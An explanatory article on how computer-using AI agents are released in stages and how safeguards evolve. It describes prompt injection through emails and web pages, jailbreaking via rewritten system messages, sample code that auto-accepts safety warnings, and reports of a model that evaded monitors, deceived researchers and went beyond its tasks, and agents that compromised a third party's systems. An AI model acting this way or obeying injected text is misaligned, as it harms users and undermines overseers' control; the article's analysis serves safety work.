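# Staged release of computer-using AI agents and how feedback shapes their safeguards

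## What is a computer-using agent, and what is a staged release?

A computer-using agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software through its graphical interface. It works from images of the screen and sends clicks and keystrokes, so it can use a web shop, a spreadsheet or an old accounting program without a special connection to each one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made such an agent available to outside programmers in October 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in January 2025 with Operator, which works in a web browser.

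Both companies used staged release, which means they gave their agents to successively larger groups and could change or stop them between steps. OpenAI calls the policy behind this "iterative deployment", meaning that a company releases a system early to learn about its risks and improves it while people use it. Whether this has made the agents safer is an empirical question. Answering it requires knowing how an agent gets from a request to a click, and what a company can still change once people depend on the agent.

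### From a request to a click

The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's public report on the tests, risks and safeguards of its Operator agent, lists ordering groceries first among everyday tasks. Suppose a user asks for milk, spinach and two avocados from an online shop. The software around the model takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to the model with the request. The model replies with an action, such as a left click at the coordinates 640, 60, which is 640 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 60 from the top, where this shop has its search box. The software moves the pointer there and clicks. It then sends a new screenshot to the model, which types "milk", presses Enter, scrolls down and clicks the button beside a carton. This continues until the model replies without requesting another action or needs the user, for example to log in.

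According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's current documentation for programmers, Claude only sends requests, and the customer's own program carries them out on a machine the customer controls. Claude can request 17 kinds of action, including dragging, holding down a key and zooming in on small print. Anthropic's sample program stops after a fixed number of rounds so that a stuck agent doesn't keep running up charges.

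Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the loop as a pair of formulas, here slightly simplified. The first describes the model's choice:

$$a_t \sim \pi(q, h_t)$$

Here $q$ is the user's task, $\pi$ is the model, and $h_t$ is the history of screenshots and actions so far. From the task and the history the model draws its next action, $a_t$. The second formula describes what the software, $S$, does with that action:

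$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = S(s_t, a_t)$$

The software carries out the action, moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and returns a new screenshot, $o_{t+1}$. The model receives the screenshot but not the state, so it has no information about a setting three menus down until it opens the menu. Whatever a web page displays also enters $h_t$, which the model uses to choose its next step.

Because the model sees separate pictures rather than continuous video, it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them. Anthropic compared this view to a flipbook in *Developing a computer use model*, its post on the 2024 beta. Claude can now return several actions in one reply, such as clicking, typing and pressing Enter, and may see the result only at the end. This saves time, but a single batch of actions can complete a purchase. Anthropic therefore tells programmers who want human approval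 for important steps to place the check before each action in the batch.

A chatbot that only returns text would answer the grocery request with a shopping list. The user would still have to do the shopping, and would probably notice if the list included far too much of an item.

Other agents act through tools that programmers built for them. If the shop offers an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that it accepts from other programs, an agent can put two avocados in the basket with one command. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, give the example of booking a one-hour meeting. The tool-calling agent makes a single call to the calendar, while the screen-operating agent opens the calendar's web page, finds the right day, fills in the fields and clicks to save. The owner of an API can also guard each command separately, and so could let an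 agent fill a basket but not pay. An agent with a mouse and a logged-in browser can click any button that the user can, including the ones that delete things. But it can also work in software that has no API, and the user can watch each click.

Zhang and colleagues also judged screen-operating agents slower and less reliable, but the claim about reliability is now dated. When Aggarwal and Welleck gave Google's Gemini Flash models the same work through a screen and through text commands, the scores differed by at most four points on each of four kinds of task, and the screen scored higher on two. Their tasks, which involved moving through 3D scenes and marking objects in images and video, were quite different from shopping, but they cite similar results for ordinary software. The two designs are also merging. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Build production agents with computer use*,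 introduced a browser tool that lets Claude read a web page's structure alongside the screenshot and select a button by its identity instead of its position.

### Three sources of harm

OpenAI identified three ways Operator could cause harm: a user could ask for something harmful, the model could make a mistake, or a website could attack the model.

In the first case, the agent may work perfectly while carrying out a harmful request. OpenAI's example is a user who wants regulated chemicals delivered to a home address. In the second, the request is harmless, but the agent makes a mistake carrying it out. During OpenAI's trials, an early version of Operator sent an email to the wrong person and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI ranked such errors by how much damage they do and how easily the user can undo them. Buying the wrong pair of shoes does little harm, so Operator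 can make purchases but asks the user before completing them. OpenAI considered stock trading too risky and ruled it out.

The third source is prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions in content that the agent reads, to make it act against the user's wishes. In OpenAI's illustration, a user tells Operator to open Gmail and check the mail. One message, apparently from the user, contains a link and a request to fill in a survey. Operator reports this and asks whether to go ahead. If it had opened the survey without asking, whoever wrote the email would have been steering the agent. Filling in a survey may do little harm, but a request to forward last month's bank statement would work in the same way. OpenAI also classed prompt injection as a model mistake, which is reasonable because the attack succeeds only if the model mistakes text on the screen for an order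 from its user. Anthropic still warns programmers that Claude sometimes makes this mistake, even when the text contradicts what the user asked for.

The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{attempted attacks}}$$

Operator's susceptibility score at launch, 23% on 31 scenarios, is a figure of this kind. It is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of users' tasks that led to harm, and OpenAI had built the set from scenarios that had worked against older versions of the model. A different set would give a different rate for the same agent. An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability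 $1-(1-p)^k$. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The steps of a release

Companies skip some of the following steps and change their order, but most releases of computer-using agents combine several of them.

| Step | Who uses the agent | What the company can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Everything, including the decision to release at all |
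| Trusted testers | Invited outsiders, often paid to attack the system | The model, the safeguards and the launch date; any tester's access |
| Research preview | A limited group who know that the product is unfinished | The tasks the agent accepts, the sites it may visit, the size of the group, the preview itself |
| Developer beta | Programmers who build their own products on the model through an API | The model and the checks on the company's servers, but not the customers' own software |
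| Subscription tiers | Paying customers, plan by plan and often country by country | The pace of widening and the limits on each plan |
| General availability | All customers of a plan, without an experimental label | Technically as much as before, but customers expect notice and continuity |

Operator went through the early steps in order. OpenAI's staff first attacked a version with no safeguards, ready to step in before it did real damage. The company then added initial safeguards and brought in outside red teamers from twenty countries to attack the system and find its weaknesses. On January 23, 2025, OpenAI opened a research preview to US Pro subscribers, as announced in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). Selected outside developers got access to the underlying model through the API that March.

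As long as the model runs on the company's servers, the company can retrain it, add a check or switch it off at any step, but it has less freedom to do so without warning as the release progresses. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its schedule for retiring models, a generally available model gets at least six months' notice and a preview may get as little as two weeks, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. OpenAI announced on April 22, 2026 that it would retire the preview model from March 2025, and shut it down three months later, on July 23. Consumers can get less notice. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, users of the company's Atlas browser had about 30 days to move before its last day, August 9, 2026.

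The developer beta differs from the other steps because the company gives customers control of part of the system. In Anthropic's 2024 beta, customers supplied the computer and Claude sent back commands, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on its first day in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024). Anthropic can improve the model behind such a product, but it cannot add a confirmation screen to a customer's program or stop the customer from running the agent on a machine full of private files. OpenAI took back some of this control in September 2026, when it added computer use to the public beta of its Agents API. The browser now runs on OpenAI's machines, though the customer's application still handles sign-in and the approval of websites.

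### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

The precedent for staged release is GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published it in four sizes during 2019, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, staff monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and four outside institutions studied misuse, bias and ways of detecting machine-written text. They found some discussion of misuse but very little sign of anyone attempting it, though Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals would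 be hard to observe. Meanwhile, researchers from Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, called the staged release "a useful experiment". OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by audience, so each size became permanently available to everyone at once.

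Irene Solaiman later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and set out a more general scheme in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). It distinguishes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, reachable through an API, downloadable, and fully open, with training data and code included. More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to study but give its developer less control over the risks, while more closed ones concentrate power in a few large companies. Staged release fits awkwardly into this list because it is the only level that describes a change over time. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) treats it as a process in which access widens in stages and narrows again when a company retires a model. The formal level also does not determine who can use a system in practice, a point that *Beyond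 Release* (2025) develops under the heading of access. For example, Anthropic's first beta was public, but trying it meant starting a virtual machine from a command line, which kept most people out.

### Hosted agents and published weights

On Solaiman's gradient, whether a company can act on what it learns after release depends on whether its system is hosted or downloadable. A model's weights are the parameters set by training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can fix a weakness once for every user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that once a company publishes the weights, it cannot recall every copy or guarantee that users will install an update. OpenAI accepted this when it published the weights of two models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that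 attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

When OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in 2020, it kept the weights private and gave access through an API in private beta. Its first stated reason was that selling access would pay for its research, but it also said that it could widen access over time and cut it off if harmful uses appeared (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI (2024) later described how it and Microsoft had used such control to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run private copies without ever contacting the company.

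This control lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with hosted access and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. A company also can't use this control to undo what an agent has already done, such as sending an email, though it can stop a hosted agent from taking further actions for every user at once.

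## Why is access limited at first, and what decides when it widens?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly released browser-operating agents first to invited testers or to subscribers on their most expensive plans, although a company that can switch off a hosted agent for every user at once could release it to everyone and rely on that switch. Some of the reasons they give concern safety, while others concern the cost of running the agent or the law in a particular region. The difference matters because a company that limits access to save computing power can lift the limit when computing gets cheaper, whether or not the agent has become safer.

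### What a company can't find out in its own tests

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. The company argued that internal tests cannot reproduce what real users ask for, which sites they visit or what the malicious content they encounter looks like.

OpenAI measured how often Operator made mistakes by running the model, without safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected people to set. The model made 13 errors, 8 of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. A test of 100 prompts will reveal common errors but few rare ones. If an agent makes a particular serious mistake in one task out of a thousand, the chance that the mistake never appears in 100 tasks is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. A thousand users who each give the agent ten tasks would together encounter it about ten times.

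Outside red teamers were testing an agent connected to the real internet, so OpenAI advised them not to give it tasks that could do real harm. Some built mock websites, databases and emails to demonstrate attacks safely. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings "may not fully capture the worst-case real-world risks", and gave this as its reason for starting with a limited group.

This reasoning is sound but a little uncomfortable. If the professionals had to stay away from real harm, the first people who could run into the worst cases were paying subscribers using their own email accounts and credit cards. Keeping the group small exposes fewer people while the company is still learning what can go wrong, but it doesn't make the agent safer for those who have access.

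OpenAI also wanted to watch the first users closely. It planned to combine automated checks with human review, and to use what its investigators found to improve the automated checks. Human review is much easier with a few thousand users than with a hundred million. This reason for limiting access has probably weakened since. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model said that automated monitors would cover all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, which would take significant computing power. A company that can do this no longer needs to keep its user base small to watch it closely, at least for failures that the monitors can recognise. However, OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers pushed it to.

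### Anthropic's argument for releasing while the stakes were low

These are reasons to start small. In October 2024, when Anthropic opened computer use to developers, it also gave a reason to start early.

The argument drew on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for models that might contribute to a catastrophe. The policy assigned each model an AI Safety Level, a grade of precautions loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic first checked whether the ability to use a computer moved Claude up a level. It concluded that clicking and typing mainly made it easier for Claude to apply skills it already had, so the added risks were present-day ones such as prompt injection and misuse. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore stayed at Level 2 and needed no stronger safeguards than those already in place.

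The second half of Anthropic's argument was that future models would present catastrophic risks and need Level 3 or 4 safeguards, and that computer use might then make those risks worse. Anthropic judged it better to release computer use right away and "begin grappling with any safety issues before the stakes are too high" than to introduce it in a much more dangerous model.

It helped that Claude was not yet good at using computers. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, while people generally score 70 to 75%. While Anthropic was recording its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it broke off a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. With a US election approaching, Anthropic still steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing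 with government websites.

OpenAI's tests of Operator three months later support the premise that the stakes were low. In one test, the agent had to find a virus's genome in a public database and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never copied the letters correctly. Operator completed 1% of the biology tasks overall, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk Low, the lowest grade on the scale it used at the time.

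If each model is more dangerous than the last, though, the argument for releasing now rather than later would justify a release at any date. Anthropic's version avoided this problem because it depended on Claude being at Level 2. That condition held for seven months, until May 2025, when Anthropic applied Level 3 safeguards to the newly released Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model could help people build weapons of mass destruction.

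Early lessons may not fully carry over to later models, because an agent that can't copy 60 letters provides little evidence about how a very capable one will fail. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues generally for learning from real-world use but concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. Twenty months earlier, OpenAI had rated Operator Low. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that run on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations.

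This partly supports Anthropic's argument. OpenAI had been running browser agents since Operator, before it added computer use to a Critical model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted prompt injection significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to make purchases without permission or destroy data. Two years of practice with everyday harms plausibly contributed to these improvements, but OpenAI also changed how it trained the model, and its published results don't separate the two effects.

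But limiting customers' access could not have prevented one of the most serious failures of 2026, because no customer was using the agents involved. During a hacking test inside OpenAI, the company's agents compromised a third party's systems, in what it calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and later built a test that offered models a tempting target outside their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the target in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. A small public preview helps a company learn about users, websites and attackers, but much less about what a capable model does before anyone outside the company has it.

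### Four releases compared

Anthropic's argument also did not settle when to move from one group of users to the next, and companies have given quite different reasons for doing so.

| Agent | Who got it first | Stated reason for the limit | How access widened | Stated reason for widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Mariner (Google) | December 2024: invited testers | Early prototype, slow and not always accurate; new risks still under study | May 2025: US subscribers to the AI Ultra plan | Technical progress, including handling several tasks at once |
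| Operator (OpenAI) | January 2025: Pro subscribers in the US | Close monitoring, to strengthen safeguards before a broader release | February and March 2025: Pro subscribers in more countries, then in the EU. July 2025: Plus and Team subscribers, through its successor | The end of an initial testing period |
| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | August 2025: 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | Internal tests can't reproduce real browsing; some attacks still succeeded | November 2025: all Max subscribers. December 2025: all paid plans | Better resistance to prompt injection, for the November step |
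| Dots (OpenAI) | September 2026: Pro and Business Premium subscribers, with Pro access excluding the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland | Computing cost; learning how people use the agent | December 2026: Plus and Business Standard subscribers, and Europe | Greater efficiency and reliability; regulatory approvals in Europe |

Anthropic tied the expansion of Claude for Chrome to a safety measurement more directly than developers did for the other three, since it published attack success rates both when the pilot began and when it expanded.

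Operator's route to wider access was less direct. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) reports that it reached Pro subscribers in countries including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and the UK in February, and in the EU on March 13. OpenAI said then that Plus, Team and Enterprise users would follow after the initial testing period. Those users instead got a different product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) describes it as combining Operator's use of websites with the company's research tool and a virtual computer of its own. Pro, Plus and Team subscribers could all switch it on the day it was announced.

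The plans differed mainly in how much subscribers could use the agent, with 400 messages a month for Pro and 40 for the others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. OpenAI acknowledged that the new agent's overall risk was higher, so the audience and the agent's powers grew on the same day. Six months of experience with Operator applied to the part of the system that came from Operator, but Plus subscribers were among the first customers to try the rest.

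### How Dots spread from Pro to Plus

Dots began more cautiously, at least in who could have one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a gradual rollout to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans. Enterprise customers got a beta that was off until an administrator enabled it. For the first month, using Dots did not count against a subscriber's allowance, which presumably gave OpenAI more usage to learn from.

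When a reporter asked why OpenAI was starting with Pro, chief executive Sam Altman said that the feature needs a lot of computing power and that a limited rollout would help both OpenAI and its users learn how people use it, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). He did not present the limit as permanent, and told journalists to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by the newsletter Platformer.

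Of the reasons for limiting access, computing cost had the most influence on what followed. In early November Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called Dots "compute-heavy" and said that bringing them to the masses would take a breakthrough in efficiency. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes how OpenAI then cut the cost. During November it began sending some tasks to models that need less computing than Astra, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, and later that month it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in LifeVal, the company's own test of jobs such as booking classes and ordering groceries.

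On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, compared with $100 for the cheapest Pro plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also lists the Business Standard plan as getting access and says Dots are now on by default for Enterprise customers, though Ortiz reports that the default changes only after a free trial ends on January 13.

Learning from users also played a part. OpenAI told reporters that its Pro subscribers, whom it described as eager early adopters, had helped it make Dots more reliable and more capable, but it gave no figures for either improvement. In the explanations that Forlini and Ortiz report, OpenAI didn't claim that Dots had become harder to attack or less likely to do damage. It may have had such evidence, but an outsider can't tell whether that evidence affected the date.

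The way OpenAI saved money also complicates testing on a small group first. Pro subscribers began with agents that ran on GPT-6 Astra. By the time Plus subscribers got Dots, OpenAI had started dividing the work among several models, some only weeks old. A cheaper model may be just as safe, but two months of experience with Astra does not show that.

The timing of Astra's release is further evidence that its Critical rating did not set the limit on Dots. OpenAI released the model first to selected organisations, on September 3, and promised it to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers "in the coming days", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Plus subscribers were therefore due to get the model almost three months before they could have a personal agent built on it. Because of the rating, OpenAI did restrict advanced cybersecurity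 work, which only a small group of testers could use Astra for at first. A programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would at first slow or stop some legitimate tasks, and said that it would adjust them over time. It had made a similar choice with Operator, whose first release it tuned to err on the side of refusing tasks.

OpenAI has also released individual features of Dots in stages. At the end of October, it began a beta that let Pro subscribers in the US text their agents. OpenAI said it had first done extensive penetration testing, using hired specialists and its own models to try to break in.

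Forlini points out that OpenAI often gives new features to its higher tiers first, as it did with its coding tool Codex in 2025. This makes it hard to infer a safety motive from the order in which plans got access. Competition may also have hurried the next step. Meta offers its personal agent, Muse, without a subscription and plans to take a cut of transactions, so while Dots required a $100 plan, Meta could sign up people who would never pay that much. This is only an inference from the market, and OpenAI has not given competition as a reason.

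### Did anyone name the figure in advance?

None of the companies behind these four agents said at launch what result would justify the next step. OpenAI promised to widen access to Operator after a testing period but didn't say what the tests would have to find. Fry said wider access to Dots depended on a breakthrough in efficiency but gave no target cost per task. Anthropic's 2024 post invited feedback from developers but set no figure for ending the beta. Anthropic came closest with Claude for Chrome, saying it wanted attack success rates much closer to zero before making the extension more widely available. Attack success rate is the right measure, but a drop from 20% to either 5% or 0.1% would fit that description, and the difference between those two rates matters a lot when an attacker can try many times.

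A company under pressure to launch can describe almost any improvement as sufficient if it hasn't set a threshold for widening access beforehand. Medical researchers register the outcomes a trial will measure before they run it to prevent a similar problem. A usable commitment might state the highest acceptable attack success rate on a named set of attacks, the number of attempts each attacker gets, and the highest acceptable rate of mistakes that users can't undo. An outsider could then check whether the company had kept to it.

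There are reasonable objections to publishing a test threshold. Attackers change their methods, so an agent could pass a test written six months ago and still fail against an attack invented last week. A company may also train its model to pass the published test and neglect other attacks. These are mostly reasons to update the test and have someone else run it. A company could publish the threshold together with a rule for adding new attacks. It would lose some freedom over its launch dates, which is probably the larger obstacle.

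### What the companies' own frameworks require

Both companies have published rules that tie some decisions to a model's abilities. These rules don't include the missing thresholds because they deal with much larger harms than most users of a browser agent face.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which its April 2025 version defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws, as Astra can, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

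OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards for a model rated Critical, both during development and before release. With Astra, OpenAI aimed to guard against criminals using the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The framework led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections.

Even so, the final test is whether OpenAI judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of cybersecurity tests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not say what percentage would have been too low. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

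The framework does not require OpenAI to start with a small group, offer an agent to Pro users before Plus users, or reach a particular success rate against prompt injection. An agent could empty a customer's bank account, and the harm would still fall far short of the framework's definition of severe. The same loss across a million customers might begin to qualify, but the framework bases its thresholds on what a model is able to do, and ordinary mistakes with money are not among the abilities it tracks.

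Anthropic's policy has a similar scope, but it became less binding in one respect in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The policy now relies more on published risk reports, in which the company argues that the dangers are acceptable. This somewhat weakens the October 2024 argument for releasing computer use at Level 2, which rested partly on firm rules applying at Levels 3 and 4. Under both versions, expanding a browser extension from a thousand subscribers to all of them was a product decision, which Anthropic could make on whatever evidence it found convincing.

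### When test results did stop a release

On September 28, 2026, the day before it unveiled Dots, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the company had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against actions the model took without permission, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

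TechSpot called this a delay, while Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, called it a cancellation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later. Either way, OpenAI gave up something of commercial value, because a personal agent needs a model that can work longer without supervision. OpenAI launched Dots on schedule with the older GPT-6 Astra, and its executives made a point of telling reporters this.

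This is the clearest case in which safety findings determined the timing, and it happened before any public release. It also shows how much depends on the company's judgement, since OpenAI ran the tests, decided how much deception was too much, and chose when to announce the result.

### Governments, regulators and websites

Outsiders have some influence over timing, most visibly European regulators in these releases. Subscribers in the EU waited seven weeks longer than Americans for Operator and nine weeks longer for Dots, and ChatGPT agent was also unavailable in the EEA and Switzerland at launch. Ortiz attributes the Dots delay to the time regulatory approvals took, but does not say which ones. They may have concerned privacy or competition rather than the agent's resistance to attack, so the delay alone is not evidence of an extra safety check.

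In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before their release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare describes a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials can therefore influence when the model behind an agent is released. After that, the company still chooses which subscribers get the agent, and when.

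Websites can also limit where an agent can work after a company has released it to more people. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent failed to identify itself properly. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from OpenAI and Google.

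## What changes when developers get the agent first?

Anthropic released computer use to developers in October 2024, ten months before it let subscribers try Claude for Chrome. OpenAI released Operator to subscribers first and later offered the model behind it to developers. When a company releases an agent through an API, its customers decide what the agent can reach and who approves its actions. The company also has to go through those customers to learn from most of the people who use the agent.

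### Anthropic's public beta

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced the beta on Anthropic's API and two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Asana, Canva, Cognition, DoorDash, Replit and The Browser Company were already trying it on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Replit was using Claude to test apps while Replit's own agent built them. Anthropic described the ability as experimental and encouraged developers to start with low-risk tasks.

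The API supplied the model and the definitions of three tools: one for the screen, mouse and keyboard, one for editing text files, and one for typing commands. The developer had to provide the rest, which Anthropic listed in its first documentation: an isolated computer, code to carry out Claude's requests on it, a loop to send the results back, and a way for users to start a task. The API also added a standing instruction that Claude had access to a "sandboxed computing environment", meaning one sealed off from other systems. It added this instruction whether or not the developer had built a sandbox.

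To make the sandbox easier to set up, Anthropic published a reference implementation, a complete working example with a web page for typing requests. It ran in a Docker container, which isolates software from the rest of the machine. This was a sensible safeguard because it made the safer setup also the quickest one. But developers could ignore it, along with Anthropic's four other recommendations: give the agent few privileges, keep passwords and other sensitive data away from it, restrict it to a list of approved websites, and have a person confirm consequential decisions. Anthropic also asked developers to tell their own users about the risks and get their consent.

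Anthropic kept the checks that could run on its own servers. It had built classifiers, models that sort material into categories, to detect when a customer was using the computer tools and whether harm was occurring. Its main concerns were spam, misinformation and fraud. It also monitored requests for activity related to the US election.

The first documentation warned about prompt injection but described no automatic check for it. By 2025, Anthropic was running classifiers on screenshots. When these flagged a possible injection, they steered Claude to ask the user before its next action.

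### OpenAI's API preview

OpenAI was more selective. On March 11, 2025, it offered its model as a research preview to some developers on usage tiers 3 to 5, which it assigns largely by how much a customer has paid. Being on one of these tiers didn't guarantee access. In *New tools for building agents*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one tier 3 customer said the model appeared in the list of available models and disappeared a few hours later.

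In an update to Operator's system card, OpenAI identified four risks that the API added. One was that the model would make more mistakes outside the browser, where it had less practice. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. OpenAI recommended human oversight and supplied a Docker starter kit, which can limit the damage from mistakes but does not make them less likely.

API customers could also rewrite the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. This made it easier to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to do things OpenAI had trained it to refuse. OpenAI expanded its monitoring to look for jailbreaks. It can cut off a customer based on what the monitoring finds, but the model may already have carried out the request.

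Prompt injection could also do more damage. An attacker who hijacks an agent in an isolated browser can misuse any accounts logged in there. If the agent runs directly on somebody's computer, the attacker may also reach files and other programs, and has more places to hide instructions. OpenAI carried over Operator's checks for malicious instructions and sensitive websites, and the starter kit also helped reduce this risk. The last risk was scale, because a customer's program could send spam or attempt fraud in much greater volume than a person using Operator. OpenAI's expanded monitoring covered suspicious patterns of use.

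OpenAI had testers try to jailbreak the API version, provoke mistakes outside the browser and find sensitive tasks where the model failed to ask for confirmation. It concluded that the existing safeguards helped but left room for mistakes and misuse by developers. It gave no failure rates for these tests, so outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards helped.

The checks for malicious instructions also depended on developers. When OpenAI's system detected a problem, it attached a warning with an identification code to the model's proposed action. The developer's software had to send the code back before the agent could continue. OpenAI meant this pause to let a person read the warning, but software can return the code without showing the warning to anyone. *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, a company that hosts browsers for agents, includes starter code that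 accepts every warning automatically. Steel tells developers to change this setting and require human approval before using the code in a real product. OpenAI now publishes a safer example, which stops at a warning unless the developer adds an approval step.

### Google's controls and their defaults

Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use through its API in October 2025. The *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* relied on safety evaluations already reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general model underlying the agent, along with further tests and red teaming. The Decoder reported at launch that a separate safety service reviewed each action before the customer's software carried it out.

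In June 2026, Google built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its cheaper models. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* pointed out that Google said it had trained the model against prompt injection but published no research or red-team results to support the claim.

Google still labels the tool a preview. Its safety service can allow an action, require the user's confirmation or block it. Seven policies cover payments, sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to data, consent banners and legal agreements. Developers can turn some of these off, but the model may still prompt the user for confirmation.

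Google can also scan screenshots for hidden instructions and block the agent when it finds them, but this protection is off unless the developer turns it on. Anthropic's scan is on unless the customer asks support to turn it off. A developer who keeps the default settings would have the scan with Claude but not with Gemini. Google's sample code for confirmations has a similar weakness to Steel's, in that it prints the warning and then continues, with a comment marking where the developer should ask the user.

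### A company automates its invoices

Suppose a wholesaler receives invoices as PDF files and has an old accounting program without an API. The wholesaler builds an agent with Claude that opens each PDF, reads the supplier's name and the total, types them into the program and clicks Save.

The wholesaler's programmer puts the accounting program on a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the office network. She gives the agent a login that can create draft invoices but cannot approve payments or change suppliers' bank details. She also writes code to compare each saved entry with the original invoice. A bookkeeper approves the drafts.

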